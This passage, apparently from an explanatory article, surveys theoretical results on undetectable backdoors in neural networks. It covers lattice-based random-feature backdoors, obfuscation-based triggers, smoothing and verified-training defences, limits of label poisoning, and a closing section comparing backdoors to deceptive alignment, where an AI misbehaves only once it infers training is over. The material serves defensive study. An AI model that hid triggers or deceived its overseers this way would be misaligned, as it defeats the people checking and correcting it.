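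Counting therefore can't work as a static test for this backdoor. Dividing the inputs, counting the examples and judging the model from the result is itself a fast test, so it would accept honest and backdoored networks almost equally often. The training data doesn't help distinguish them because the trainer uses the same data in both cases.

Runtime detection remains possible. Triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data, so a suitable division of the input space might put them in empty regions. That division could be hard to find because the trigger may change only a few features, and a division that ignores those features puts triggered inputs among ordinary ones. For inputs with d features, the trigger changes at most about d^ε of them, where the trainer can choose any ε above zero. With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, that is about 10 features.

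The theorem is less alarming for ordinary networks because their hidden layers are also trained, and Goldwasser and her co-authors leave open whether the backdoor could survive that training. The trigger is also the same fixed addition to every input, so a defender who captured one triggered input and its original could recover the key by subtracting the original. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone without the key can quickly find even stronger adversarial examples, so the key gives the trainer no exclusive power.

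### Backdoors that leave too little evidence

A defender with unlimited computing time could in principle detect the key hidden in the random features. Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that even this defender would usually miss. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies n inputs by random numbers to give a smaller number m of totals, and training never changes this layer.
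- The later layers neither greatly magnify small differences nor greatly shrink large ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The malicious trainer changes only how it generates the first layer's random numbers, and keeps the training data and all later steps the same as in honest training. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m totals, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs and 100 totals, this bound is about 0.1. A defender who was equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored network could then identify it correctly at most about 55 per cent of the time, however long they spent on it.

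The backdoor leaves very little evidence because honest networks have almost the same weakness. It is a list of 1s and −1s that the trainer can add to an input while hardly changing the network's output. Such lists almost always exist for an honest random layer too, but nobody can find one quickly if lattice problems are hard. The malicious trainer knows one because it generated the list and the layer together. The backdoored network differs from an honest one mainly because somebody knows its weakness, and the weights contain almost no trace of this knowledge.

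The trainer can use the list to make the network treat two different inputs as nearly identical, which could let a forbidden item pass as a permitted one, but can't use it to choose an output. The harm depends on the scale of the inputs. Changing each pixel's brightness by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 is invisible, and a good network should ignore it, but changing every answer in a questionnaire by one point out of ten could matter.

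The result also depends on the first layer compressing its inputs heavily. The trainer's advantage over outsiders is roughly 2^(n/m)/√(nm), before allowing for distortion in the later layers. For 10,000 inputs (n) and 100 totals (m), this is about 10^27. If the first layer only halves the number of inputs, 2^(n/m) is 4 and √(m/n) is 0.7, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

### Triggers that a fast runtime test cannot recognise

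Proofs about static detection don't apply to the backdoor game, because the defender in this game judges a particular input. But Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defender can lose this game too. Their proof uses Boolean circuits of limited size, which can compute much the same things as neural networks. All n-bit inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor changes the circuit's answer on just one of the 2^n inputs. In this setting, no fast test can do noticeably better than guessing.

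The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. The first, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites circuits so that if two circuits always give the same outputs, no fast test can tell their rewritten versions apart. The second, a puncturable pseudorandom function, has outputs that look random to anyone without its key. Whoever holds the key can make a "punctured" key that computes the function on every input except one and reveals nothing useful about the output for that input.

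The honest function in the proof is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The attacker replaces the function's key with one punctured at the trigger and stores the correct answer for the trigger separately. The function still gives the same answers everywhere, so obfuscation hides the change. The attacker then flips the stored answer. The defender can't work out what the answer should have been, so can't tell that it is wrong. The trigger is also a random input, so it doesn't look unusual.

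An ordinary training set wouldn't help the defender against this construction. Random examples labelled by the honest function would almost certainly miss the trigger, and the defender could get the same labels by running the suspect function on them. Counting would also fail, because the trigger is a random input.

The defender here has enough information but too little computing time. With unlimited time, the voting defence would succeed because the backdoor affects so few inputs.

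Bogdanov and colleagues describe backdoors built with this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. In the proof, both the honest function and the backdoored one are obfuscated. But a client who orders an ordinary network from a specified recipe has no reason to accept an obfuscated one, and could refuse it without having to decide whether it contains a backdoor.

### The cryptographic findings of autumn 2026

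On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had separately reported an attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make cryptography more efficient.

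| Assumption | What depends on it | Effect of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Short steps are hard to find in arbitrary lattices | The random-feature backdoor, and the trainer's exclusive advantage in the work of Bogdanov and colleagues | Apparently none |
| A tightly linked group hidden in a random network of links is hard to find | The ReLU backdoor with one hidden layer | Neither announcement appears to bear on it |
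| One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The proof that fast runtime detection can fail | Unclear while the weak systems remain secret |

The entry for arbitrary lattices relies on *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers. Anthropic's attack needs a quantum computer and exploits structure that arbitrary lattices lack. Even against the smallest versions of NIST's structured-lattice standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and CIRG thinks some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for those systems.

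Obfuscation looks more exposed to the undisclosed weaknesses, because its best-established constructions rely partly on elliptic curves, which NIST's post-quantum standards don't use. If the weaknesses affected those curves, there would be less reason to think these constructions are secure, although obfuscation might still be possible by other means.

A proof that P equals NP, with a practical algorithm, would weaken these results far more, because it would rule out one-way functions and break the lattice assumptions. The theorem on statistical undetectability would still hold, because it applies even to defenders with unlimited computing time.

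### Averaging over altered inputs

Goldwasser and her co-authors suggest using randomised smoothing to neutralise some backdoors without finding them. The defender makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy, runs the model on them, and averages the answers.

Their example of a malicious loan classifier shows why smoothing can work. Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan of £10,000 but approves one of £10,037 because the last digits carry a trigger. If the bank also tries amounts up to £500 higher or lower and averages the answers, the result will be a refusal, because almost none of those amounts will have the trigger. Smoothing guarantees that inputs much closer together than the noise level get similar answers, whatever the attacker has put in the model. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on the correct answer also changing smoothly, which the bank can check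 on real data.

An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or one that still works when noise corrupts part of it. More noise would give more protection but also blur distinctions the model needs.

Smoothing wouldn't stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. Adding the secret list to an input changes the first layer's totals only slightly. Adding noise to both the original and the altered input leaves that difference just as small, so their averaged outputs remain close.

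Training the suspect model further is also an unreliable defense. Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further gradient training never changes its weights. The rebuilt network gives the same answers, has one more layer, and is larger by at most a constant factor. A network that never changes during training would look suspicious, though, so a defender could reject it.

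### Controlling the training randomness

If the secret is in the random numbers, a complete record of training has to include them as well as the data. Asking the trainer to disclose them isn't enough, because no fast test can distinguish the altered numbers from honest ones. Goldwasser and her co-authors propose three alternatives. The client can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, provided at least one is honest.

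If a network has a fixed random first layer, a client who chooses the random seed can check that layer without repeating any training. The client and trainer agree on a standard random-number generator, and the client uses it with the seed to reproduce the layer. If the delivered layer differs, the trainer didn't follow the instructions. This check would rule out both of the random-layer backdoors above, but it wouldn't reveal changes to later layers.

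Training changes every layer of most neural networks, so the client would have to verify the whole run. Cryptographic methods can do this, but producing the proof takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. The client must also know exactly which procedure to request. If the client is paying for the trainer's expertise, the trainer may choose the procedure, and a proof that the trainer followed it wouldn't show that it was safe.

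### Backdoors taught through labels

Kaneko examines whether an attacker could get the same kind of secrecy by poisoning data. The rule that recognises triggers can enter a model through the labels of poisoned examples, specially designed training inputs, the training randomness or direct changes to the weights. The model can also receive a secret in its prompt or call an outside service when it runs. The cryptographic attacks above use the training randomness or direct control of the model.

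Kaneko's proof rules out such secrecy for backdoors taught through labels alone, because a defender with enough labelled examples can learn the rule the same way the model did. A secret in the prompt doesn't help the attacker either, since anyone with full access can read it.

The attacker's training inputs, the defender's examples, and the inputs on which the backdoor is tested must all come from the same distribution. Kaneko notes that an attacker can make examples from this distribution hard to obtain. The theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

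Even so, the result gives developers a reason to run their own training. A developer who generates the random numbers, starts from trusted weights and controls the code can block several ways of inserting cryptographic backdoors. An attacker could still poison the labels, but poisoned labels can't hide a rule in this way. An attacker could also supply specially designed training inputs, which Kaneko's proof doesn't cover.

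### The comparison with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only while it seems to be in training. In the backdoor game, the original function represents a fully cooperative system, and the backdoored function represents a deceptive one.

The Alignment Research Center uses the comparison to argue that detection should be possible in principle. If a system misbehaved often enough in training, training would probably correct it, so any misbehaviour that survives should be rare compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, which for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters. This is the condition under which a defender with unlimited computing time can win the backdoor game. The argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

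The game is an imperfect model of deception because it draws the trigger at random, whereas a deceptive system would recognise its own triggers by reasoning about its situation. Ordinary training would also produce the deception directly, without an attacker modifying a cooperative model. Other ways of making a model more "normal" could fail just as retraining can, because deception may result from general strategies that training favours.

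The proof about obfuscated circuits applies less directly to trained networks. Training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation by accident, but people still can't understand most of what happens inside a trained network. Christiano and colleagues hope that information about the training process, including the dataset, might help a defender despite this, as the secret key would in their circuit construction. But the key would let a defender calculate the honest answer for any input, whereas a training set gives no honest answers for inputs it doesn't contain.

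The random-feature theorem also shows that a defender who has the data, the weights and the disclosed random numbers may still be unable to detect a backdoor. This doesn't refute the hope, because the theorem assumes that a malicious trainer chose the random numbers, whereas a developer worried about deceptive alignment can generate them honestly. The Alignment Research Center proposes studying new versions of the game in which the original function must come from a dataset or the defender can observe the attacker's computations.

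Counting also depends on how the defender divides the inputs. Suppose a deceptive system treats any mention of events after its training data ends as a sign that training is over. If the defender divides inputs by the date of the latest event they mention, every triggered input falls in an empty region, but so does every harmless question about recent news. If the division ignores dates, triggered inputs can fall among ordinary ones. The training set can help the defender list cues absent from it, but the defender still has to work out which of them the system uses.
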